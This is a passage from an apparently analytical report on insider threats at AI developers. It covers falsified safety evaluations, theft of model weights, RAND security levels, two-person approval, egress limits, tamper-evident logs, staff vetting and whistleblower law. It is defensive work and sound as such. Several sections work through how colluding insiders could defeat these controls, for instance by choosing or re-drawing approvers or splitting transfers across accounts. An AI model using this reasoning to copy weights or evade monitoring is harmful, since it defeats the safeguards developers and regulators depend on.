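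Daily contact can also lead supervisors to side with the people they supervise, as Crozier's foremen did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations for decades. It recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry and limits how long an inspector stays at one site. Embedded evaluators at AI developers would need similar independence. If the company can choose them, end their contracts or approve what they publish, they may report very little of what they see.

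A developer can also report on itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out what a developer should tell regulators about models it uses internally before release or never releases. Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing it, so an audit timed for the announcement would have come too late to protect the weights during those weeks.

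The proposed reports would cover whether insiders have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. To assess opportunity, the company would count how many employees and contractors can reach the weights, and how many can use versions of the model without its usual safety filters. It would also report security violations, the number of people its insider-risk programme had flagged, and tests in which a mock insider works with a foreign intelligence service. This part would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing details of the defences could help a thief. If new facts seriously undermined its argument that a model was safe to use internally, the company would have 14 days to send a full update.

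Such reports could help a regulator notice, for example, that the number of people with full access to the weights had risen from 20 to 200. Companies sometimes report unflattering facts. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. But managers who had approved a false evaluation would be very unlikely to list themselves as a threat, and at Volkswagen, people who knew about the fraud helped write the answers to regulators. The reports are therefore more useful against theft by a few employees than against falsification that managers support.

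### The law on false statements, weights and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a direct ban on falsified safety evaluations. It bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so a false result about a lesser danger might fall outside the ban.

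Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the commitments in this framework. The state can fine these companies up to $1 million per violation, including for not following their framework, but that is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. The fine falls on the company, so a conspirator who acted against its wishes has more to fear from dismissal or prosecution under other laws.

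SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered two engineers had sold a model would not have to tell California under this provision if nobody had been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with largely the same text. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois goes further and requires audits from 2028. The Gujarat results suggest that these audits will achieve much more if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor and checks the auditor's work.

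The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models that break the rules or give regulators incorrect or misleading information. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to protect their models against insider threats. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so it could check a suspicious result without relying on an auditor hired by the company.

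At the White House on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it couldn't by itself stop a company from replacing its auditor after a bad report. The board committee could help if its members are independent and the auditor reports to them, as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

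### OpenAI's secrecy agreements and protection for staff

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreements existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

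The threat could have worked even if no one carried it out. An employee with $2 million in shares who thought criticism carried a 10 per cent chance of losing them would face an expected cost of $200,000. The agreements were also secret, so people who signed couldn't easily find out whether others had the same concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticizing the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. The following month, the *Washington Post* reported on a complaint to the SEC. The complainants alleged that OpenAI's contracts had required staff to get permission before giving information to federal regulators and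 to give up any right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to report, and it later published its policy on raising concerns.

SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it bans retaliation against those who do. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform senior officers and directors every quarter.

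These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who notices that somebody swapped the tested model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. The act's anonymous channel also runs through the company, and staff who believe their employer reads their messages may not trust it.

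Staff could find an embedded evaluator easier to approach. But SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate, not reports to private auditors. Developers that admit embedded evaluators could close this gap by promising in employment contracts that staff may speak freely to the evaluators.

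## Security analyses of who can reach the weights

Audits and staff reports usually expose wrongdoing after it has happened, too late to stop someone from taking a copy of a model's weights. Security specialists try to prevent the copying, partly by arranging access so that nobody can do it alone. The controls determine how many accomplices a thief needs. Most public information about these controls comes from expert interviews, a draft standard and the developers' own policies. These sources describe what companies should do or say they do, but provide much less information about how well the controls work.

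### How RAND built its list of attacks

RAND (2024) tried to list the ways somebody might steal the weights of a frontier model. Its researchers gathered candidates from the literature and interviews with experts. They kept a candidate if they found a real attack using it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for unpublicized cases. This left 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to armed break-ins.

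The researchers also sorted attackers into five groups by their resources, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each group was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company with only basic security. They revised these scores over several rounds and in workshops. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

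Five of the 38 attacks work mainly through people. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, place a trained candidate in a job, gain leverage over the company through an investment or partnership, or get some of its executives to grant access knowingly. Executives are hard to restrain with internal controls because they can often change the rules that apply to them. RAND's list has no separate entry for two employees who agree to steal the weights, so it contains no estimate of how feasible that is.

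### What each security level asks about insiders

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each group of attackers. It generally placed each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack that the measure blocks, and then adjusted the levels with the experts. Each level also includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that affect insiders |
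|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept on servers only; control of extra copies; a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access; software that makes copying harder; approval by several people; an insider threat programme |
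| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; hardware protection for logs; occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters the site |

A company can meet RAND's SL2 even if its whole development team has access to the weights. RAND states that SL2 doesn't cover insiders and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 is the first level that covers them. RAND groups them with criminal gangs and industrial spies because defending against each takes a similar investment, though they behave very differently. SL3 covers both a disgruntled engineer acting alone and two trusted engineers acting together, though the second case is surely harder to stop.

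The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each of two layers stops 90 per cent of attempts and they fail independently, only 1 per cent of attempts get past both. Collusion can break that independence, because two colluders who each run one of the layers may be able to disable both.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which are most effective. A developer therefore can't learn from RAND how far its risk would fall if it introduced, say, a two-person rule. Nobody has compared theft rates at companies with different security levels, and there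 would be little data for such a comparison because no insider theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed.

It is also hard to tell which level a developer has reached. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a conference talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. Thiergart works with the companies' security teams, but the estimate was informal and dates from May 2025, and the companies may have improved since.

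### Fewer people and a second approver

RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure the weights unless it cuts the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

The two-person rule complicates the choice because it can make a larger group look safer. Suppose three of 200 authorised staff have secretly agreed to steal the weights, and the system assigns a second approver at random to each request. When one of the three makes a request, two of the other 199 people are accomplices, so the chance of drawing one is about 1 per cent. If only 20 people have access, including all three colluders, the chance rises to about 11 per cent (two in 19).

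But a company that cuts access from 200 people to 20 would probably remove some of the colluders too. The table assumes that the company chooses the 20 without regard to who is colluding.

| | 200 people with access | 20 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three colluders has access | 100% | 27% |
| At least two have access | 100% | 2.7% |
| A theft succeeds if colluders can choose their approver | 100% | 2.7% |
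| A theft succeeds if the system assigns approvers at random and each colluder with access tries once | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The smaller group is about ten times safer under random assignment, and safer still if people choose their own approvers. The main thing that could reverse this is if colluders are more likely than others to keep access. If the three are senior engineers whose jobs guarantee them a place among the 20, the figure returns to 11 per cent. A foreign intelligence service would also concentrate its recruiting on those 20. People who approve one another's work every day may also become close friends, which makes recruitment much easier.

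If people can choose their own approver, the rule fails because two colluders can choose each other. In the group of 200, assigning approvers at random cuts the chance that collusion succeeds from 100 to 3 per cent and takes almost no extra work.

Random assignment works only if refusals have consequences. If honest approvers can just decline and the system draws someone else, a colluder who keeps trying has an even chance of reaching an accomplice within 69 requests in the group of 200, and within seven in the group of 20. A refused request for the weights should therefore go to the security team, and the same approver should handle any revised version.

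Careless approvers can do more damage than hidden accomplices. If honest staff approve one improper request in ten, a colluder's chance of success in the group of 200 rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. The second approver therefore needs time to read each request and should judge it separately, as the experiments on two-person decisions suggest.

The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every joint authorisation involving the weights include at least one specially vetted "custodian". A custodian is more likely than a random colleague to understand the request. But the rule also shrinks the pool of possible second approvers, and a custodian who wanted to steal the weights could pick any willing colleague as the other approver unless the system assigns that person too.

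### Separate duties and protected hardware

Separating duties means that a theft requires a willing person in each role, rather than any group of the same size. For example, one engineer might write the software that handles the weights, another might check and sign it, and a third might control the encryption keys. Suppose that ten people work in each role, and that each person independently has a 1.5 per cent chance of being willing to steal. The chance that a given role contains at least one willing person is about 14 per cent, and the chance that all three roles do is about 0.3 per cent. If any three of the same 30 people could authorise the copying together, the chance of there being enough willing people would be about 1 per cent. With no control, one willing person would be enough, and the chance would be 36 per cent.

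The benefit depends on the roles being separate in practice. A manager in charge of all three roles can pressure subordinates, and a company short of specialists may give one engineer two of the roles, so a plan that should require three people requires only two.

Confidential computing reduces the number of people who could steal the weights by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. A data-centre technician or the cloud company's administrator can't read the weights without help from someone who controls the keys or approves the software that runs in that protected part. An outsider who had recruited only the technician would need a second accomplice at a different company.

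RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for routine use with large models. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues judged that commercial AI chips still fell short of what SL5 requires, and that the chipmakers' security claims did not cover physical attacks. New chips take years to design, so a developer that wants better protection has to ask chipmakers for it long before buying the chips.

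### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. It works because model weights are so large. One terabyte takes about 28 hours to transfer at 10 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. A company that took 81 days to contain the theft, the average in the research that CISA cites, would stop the transfer about five weeks before it finished under the slower limit, but would lose the weights on the second day under the faster one.

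How much collusion helps depends on where the limit applies. If each account has its own allowance of 100 kilobytes a second, two thieves working together halve the time to 58 days, and ten cut it to less than 12. If the limit applies to the whole connection out of the protected network, extra accomplices don't speed up the transfer, and the thieves would instead need someone who can change the equipment that enforces the limit. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware so that it holds even when nobody notices the attempt.

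The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than any data that legitimately has to leave, and it calls for other controls where that isn't true. Compression research published in 2026 narrows this gap, so a limit on outgoing data that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for this year's.

RAND reports a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful with almost no drawbacks, and others thought them useless and crippling. A rough calculation suggests why they differed. If a model sends each user 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second can serve only about 500 people at once. That might be enough for a research team but far too few for a popular chatbot. Both groups could be right about different systems, and a developer could set a strict limit for its unreleased models and a looser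 one for the models it sells.

Staff sometimes have to move very large files, for example between data centres. Under the SL5 draft, they would have to use encrypted drives to carry anything above the limit. This is slow, but it leaves a physical object to count and guard. The people who pack, carry and unlock the drives would then need as much scrutiny as the engineers.

### Logs that show tampering

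A log of who accessed the weights can increase the number of people a thief has to recruit to hide a theft, though it doesn't prevent the theft itself. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks the codes that follow, and someone outside the team who holds a recent code can detect the change by comparing the two. A thief would then need help from that person as well as from whoever runs the log. RAND's benchmarks include a log that nobody can edit at SL2 and above, and hardware protection of the logs at SL4 and above.

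Somebody also has to read the log, as Google learned from Linwei Ding's uploads.

Of all these controls, tamper-evident logs probably help most against falsified safety evaluations, as long as the system records the model's answers automatically.

Other controls can make falsification easier. If only 20 people may work with an unreleased model, fewer colleagues can repeat a suspicious test, and a dishonest team can cite secrecy when it refuses to answer questions. A developer can reduce this risk by letting independent testers query the model and read the test logs through software that never shows them the weights. RAND recommends such interfaces to protect the weights, but they would also let more people check an evaluation.

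### The draft standard's rules for staff

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is planning for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft notes that this doesn't mean they endorse it.

Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five sensitivity levels. Staff at the lowest level sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept some monitoring. Those at the third level and above also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth and above give notice of travel. Weight custodians, who are at the fifth level, also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at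 the highest, and again when monitoring raises a concern.

Only custodians may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Inside the networks that hold the weights, engineers may not program interactively and can run only software that others have already tested and signed. An engineer who wanted to misuse a program there would therefore need at least one reviewer to collude or fail to notice.

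These rules would stop most lone thieves, but two custodians who trust each other would satisfy many of the rules. The draft acknowledges that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a capable state's agents without government help. It proposes joint authorisation partly to compensate for weak vetting. This works if a state can place or recruit only one person. But Saudi officials allegedly cultivated two employees at Twitter, and a state willing to spend $1 billion on a model would presumably try to get two custodians.

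Copying the government's methods would also be difficult. In her talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. RAND found that experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity. In 2024, RAND concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5.

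### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Several of these controls can't stop a researcher from sharing what they remember about how a model was trained. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Such knowledge is valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of it fits into a few lines of code, so an egress limit can't contain it, and a researcher can describe it to someone without a second person's approval.

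Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attacks and again defined five levels of protection. The experts they consulted thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for every group of attackers, including amateurs. Their main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. If four teams each know one part of a training method, a thief on one team has to recruit someone from each of the other three. Under the invented recruitment figures used earlier, the chance of recruiting all three without being reported is about 1.6 per cent if they are ordinary colleagues (0.25³) and 75 per cent if they are close friends.

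Compartmentalisation is burdensome at the upper levels, where it can mean isolated offices and limits on travel and communication, but a developer doesn't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. Compartmentalisation lowers productivity, and in safety evaluations it also makes people less likely to notice that a colleague's part of the work is false, because they see only their own.

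### What developers publish about insiders

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the recommendation for models that could help with biological weapons doesn't by itself include protection against staff, though Google may do more than the framework recommends.

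OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, published in August 2025, lists access control, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a dedicated insider-risk programme, but not the number of people who could reach the weights. Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 security standard. It said that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun to limit outgoing data. These two controls bear most directly on collusion, but readers can't tell from the short public description whether staff choose their own approvers or how strict the data limit is.

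All three companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets a general goal of protection against insiders. Its measures for unreleased models include restricting access to the weights, reviewing that access at least every six months, checking the backgrounds of people who might obtain access, and training staff to recognise and report insider threats. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same goals.

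Each developer could help outsiders by publishing the smallest number of insiders who could together copy its most dangerous model. An auditor could check the figure, and publishing it would reveal little that a thief could use.

### Which insiders Anthropic left out

In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. It excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone, regardless of skill, who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore left out the employees who could reach the weights, who are the people a two-person rule is mainly meant to restrain.

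A dispute followed about the cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, that own the machines Anthropic runs its models on. A critic argued online that an executive at one of these companies could send a corporate espionage team to those machines. Since the standard listed such teams among the attackers it covered, the critic concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own commitment. The critic considered an attempt unlikely, and put the chance that any of the big cloud companies would try in the following year at about 6 per cent.

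An Anthropic employee replied that the standard excluded this threat because people with authorised access at a partner company are also insiders. The employee added that companies have their own reasons to keep this group small and vetted. The main worry with models of that ability, the employee said, was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. The critic answered that everyone else consulted had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. The critic estimated that the employee's reading excluded about 2,000 to 3,000 people, while other readers had expected 50 to 100.

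The gap matters because, if one person in 1,000 would steal the weights, a group of 75 has about a 7 per cent chance of containing a thief, and a group of 2,500 has a 92 per cent chance. The employee has the better case on what the word means, since CISA's definition also includes people outside the company who have authorised access. But a public commitment is supposed to tell outsiders what a company will defend against, and informed readers of this one differed by a factor of about 30 on how many people it left out. The employee agreed to push for clearer wording.

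In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one built around published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, though its security standard still did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. The new policy's stated goals include a central record of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for worrying behaviour by human insiders and AI models. Such a system might have detected Ding's uploads much sooner. However, the people who run it and decide which alerts to pursue would have considerable power to protect a friend.

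## Evidence on vetting and monitoring staff

An insider-risk programme is the set of checks that a company runs on its staff from recruitment until after they leave. Anthropic's planned AI search of development records would automate one part of such a programme. Studies of convicted spies and past security failures suggest that most insiders who betray an employer show warning signs first. But many loyal people show the same signs, and colleagues who notice them often do nothing.

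### What an insider-risk programme does

The programme starts with pre-employment screening, in which the employer checks a candidate's identity, work history and criminal record. For sensitive jobs, the employer may also check debts and foreign ties. The US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security (PERSEREC, 2020) reports that public online sources provide relevant and timely information on people who hold or want a security clearance.

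Once someone starts work, the company's systems log which files they open, what they copy and when they enter the building. Software compares this activity with the person's usual behavior or that of people in similar jobs, and flags anything unusual. An investigator then looks for an innocent explanation and may interview the person or call in lawyers. When employees resign, the company closes their accounts, collects their devices and reviews their recent downloads, because thefts tend to happen around the time people leave.

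Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have published lists of measures against insider threats for two decades. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) lists staff training, logging and extra caution with system administrators. A later edition from the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) added an incident response plan to the list. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) defines the goal as reducing risks to critical assets to an acceptable level.

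### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It will flag four or five malicious staff and about 50 honest ones, so about one in 12 people it flags is malicious. An alert alone is therefore very weak grounds for accusing anyone, but the detector is still useful because it cuts the number of people to examine from 5,000 to about 54.

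| Detector and staff | Malicious staff flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of flagged staff who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, five malicious staff | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| One check, one malicious employee | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| Two independent checks that must both raise an alert, five malicious staff | 4.1 | 0.5 | 89% |

A second check solves the problem of false alarms only if its errors are independent of the first check's. For example, an honest engineer finishing a late project may log in at night and copy unusually many files, and both checks would flag them.

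If the detector runs every month and flags different honest people each time, it produces about 600 false alarms a year. At four hours each, investigating them would take 2,400 hours, which is more than a full-time investigator works in a year.

People who get too many false alarms stop checking alarms. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences in 2012 at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system had been raising ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been out of order for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. The protesters were outsiders, but an investigator at an AI developer who has just cleared 50 honest engineers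 flagged by monitoring could easily dismiss the next alert too.

### Looking for groups

A detector that examines people one at a time can miss colluders who divide the work so that neither does anything very unusual. Comparing the activity of people who work together may help. Suppose that in a given month 10 per cent of honest staff and 60 per cent of colluders show some minor oddity, such as opening test records outside their own project. In a company with 5,000 honest staff, about 500 of them would show it, which is far too many to investigate. But if the company checks only pairs of engineers who approve each other's requests, both members would show it in 1 per cent of honest pairs (0.1 × 0.1) and 36 per cent of colluding pairs (0.6 × 0.6). Checking pairs therefore raises the ratio between the colluding and honest rates from 6 to 36.

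This again assumes that the two members of a pair behave independently, but teammates share deadlines. If a launch makes both members of an honest pair show the oddity 8 per cent of the time, seeing it in both is only 4.5 times as common among colluding pairs, and the company gains nothing by looking at pairs. The company also has to choose which pairs to examine. Its 5,000 staff form about 12.5 million pairs, so wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them would produce 125,000 false alarms. The company could sensibly start with people who approve each other's access and people who resign together.

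Comparing what people signed with what they did may be more useful for detecting falsified evaluations. If three reviewers state that they read the test records but the log shows that only one opened the files, the company can ask the other two to explain the discrepancy.

The evidence that such comparisons catch colluding groups comes mostly from individual cases. Carnegie Mellon's 2022 guidance recommends correlating information about employees, but the recommendation doesn't show that this works. Google identified Linwei Ding's helper only after it already suspected Ding, so that case can't show how often monitoring all employees would find a colluding group, or how many innocent teams it would flag.

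Many security systems aren't designed to detect insiders working together. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single malicious insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group of insiders. Yet insider conspiracies accounted for about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database they cite. In 1998, a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

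### What convicted spies had in common

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) looked for patterns among 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department without permission, in cases from 1985 to 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, using 392 variables. The study found no demographic profile. Nearly all the perpetrators were men, but they ranged in age from 15 to 66 and varied widely in education and family circumstances.

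Behaviour was more informative. Of the 83 perpetrators, 65 (78 per cent) showed at least one of ten warning signs, which included worrying remarks, planning and major life events. Nearly a quarter told someone other than an accomplice or the recipient of the material what they were doing. In 32 cases, other people noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

The 78 per cent figure would be more useful if the study had also covered loyal employees, many of whom also get divorced or complain about a boss. If 20 per cent of honest staff show such a sign in a given year, a company of 5,000 would have to examine about 1,000 honest people to find four malicious ones. The signs are a better reason to ask someone how they are than to investigate them.

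*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans involved in espionage, not all of them convicted. About two-thirds (138) held a security clearance when they began, so they had already passed vetting. This doesn't prove that vetting fails, because nobody knows how many spies it kept out, and people without a clearance have access to fewer secrets. But people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it, as Jaros and colleagues observe, and hiring checks can't detect an intention that forms later.

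Rechecking staff later depends on knowing what to look for, and the two studies differ on financial trouble, one of the most obvious signs. Herbig found reports of trouble with debt for a third of the spies she studied. Jaros and colleagues found that financial problems were among the least common of the official grounds for refusing a clearance. The studies used different definitions and sets of cases, so a developer shouldn't put much weight on the presence or absence of debt.

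Vetting also examines people individually, although many of these spies had partners. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance, 22 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets or remembered them from an earlier job. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, never had access to classified material. Her husband, a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, brought home notes and documents, and she transcribed them. They spied for Cuba for about 30 years and pleaded guilty in 2009. Among Americans who were recruited into espionage after 1990, 40 per cent were recruited by family or friends, and an employee's own record reveals little about who could persuade them.

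Computer monitoring can also miss material that staff physically carry out. In the cases Jaros and colleagues studied, perpetrators most often took the material out in a bag or briefcase. The researchers recommended limiting the number of places where staff can copy important files and conducting random physical inspections. An AI developer needs both measures, because a drive that holds a one-terabyte model fits in a pocket.

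### Trusted colleagues and ignored warnings

Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in October 1984, months after she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Both were Sikhs, and one was a long-serving guard and her favourite. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would have damaged her reputation for treating religions equally. Bunn and Sagan use the case to illustrate the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that someone likeable is also trustworthy. At an AI developer, brilliant early employees with access to everything may benefit most from this effect.

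Even blatant warnings can go unreported. Before an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors. Removing an officer took a lot of work, his speciality was in short supply, and he was about to transfer to another base. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. His formal evaluations were all positive, and more detailed notes stayed in local files that the army destroyed when people moved. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed that the other was following his emails to a known extremist.

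The same could happen with a much less dramatic problem, such as a manager's doubts about an evaluator's honesty. The manager may find it easier to recommend the evaluator to another team than to start an inquiry. The new manager would then see only a good reference. A developer could prevent this by sending documented concerns about someone's test results to the new team, after giving that person a chance to respond.

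Trustworthy people can also do harm under threat. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and made the managers help them steal £26 million. The bank's vault opened only if two managers acted together, and this two-person rule worked as designed but didn't stop the theft. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Screening wouldn't have prevented the robbery, though a discreet way for staff to signal duress might have.

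Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because security failed, so the cases can't show how often organisations interpret warnings correctly. Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. Still, two obstacles recur across the cases. The person who sees the problem gains nothing by reporting it, and nobody connects the separate warning signs.

### Reducing the motive

Watching staff more closely may create grievances. The SEI paper *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* argues that relying too heavily on coercive measures can make insider threats worse. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving employees reasons to act in the organisation's interests as well as penalties for not doing so. The SEI's work covers how engaged employees are in their jobs, how well they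 think the organisation supports them and how connected they feel to their co-workers.

The evidence that positive incentives reduce insider threat is encouraging but thin. It rests on three incidents and a survey. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports that 23 of about 90 organisations answered the survey. Those with more supportive management reported less computer misuse by insiders. The 67 or so that didn't answer may differ, and a well-run organisation could have both happier staff and better security without one causing the other. *Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threat* (2016) calls the research "a first step". The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) also built a computer simulation of the effect, which *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives* says still needs refining and calibrating.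 The SEI's *Our Research* lists proving that positive incentives work among its future goals.

This approach is also aimed at disgruntled employees, but colluders aren't always disgruntled. Closer ties between co-workers could even make collusion easier, and an evaluator who is grateful to the company may be more willing to falsify a test for its sake. Fair treatment is still worthwhile, but a developer that encourages close-knit teams has even more reason to choose approvers from outside those teams.

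### The argument over closer monitoring

Supporters of closer monitoring at AI developers point mainly to foreign states, which have the money and patience to recruit several insiders. They can also cite a breach at OpenAI, where a hacker got into internal messaging systems and obtained details of the company's technology, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Fortune (2024). OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public. The hacker was an outsider, but the breach showed that the company's defences could fail. Because a thief can copy weights in minutes, supporters argue that a developer has to notice suspicious behaviour before the copying starts.

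Critics object first to the loss of privacy. People mention illnesses, divorces and job applications in work messages, and software that scans for unhappy employees will collect these details about staff who have done nothing wrong.

Critics also fear that monitoring meant to stop foreign espionage will turn into suspicion of foreign staff. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, faced charges of stealing weapons designs to share with China. Bunn and Sagan note that prosecutors never proved this in court and that the judge apologised to Lee for his treatment. Supporters could cite the Gandhi and Fort Hood cases, in which fear of seeming to discriminate delayed action. But at Fort Hood, the psychiatrist's own statements were reason enough to act, whatever his religion.

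Nationality is a poor filter even if foreign employees are more likely than others to be malicious. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 staff are foreign and each is three times as likely to be malicious as a colleague who is not. Three or four of the five malicious people would then be foreign. A programme that watched only foreign staff would miss a third of the malicious people, and about 599 of every 600 employees it watched would be innocent. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 40 of the 57 perpetrators whose origins were known had been US citizens from birth.

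Heavy monitoring could also drive away recruits, especially in an industry that depends on foreign researchers. Those who dislike it can join a competitor with looser rules, which moves some of the risk to a company with weaker defences. This is a good argument for a common industry standard.

Of the effects of monitoring, the effect on whistleblowers is the most directly relevant to falsified evaluations. Suppose five people know that a test result is false and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). If they believe the company reads their messages and each person's chance drops to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 23 per cent. Legal protection helps less if the employer can identify who spoke to a regulator and find some other reason to dismiss them.

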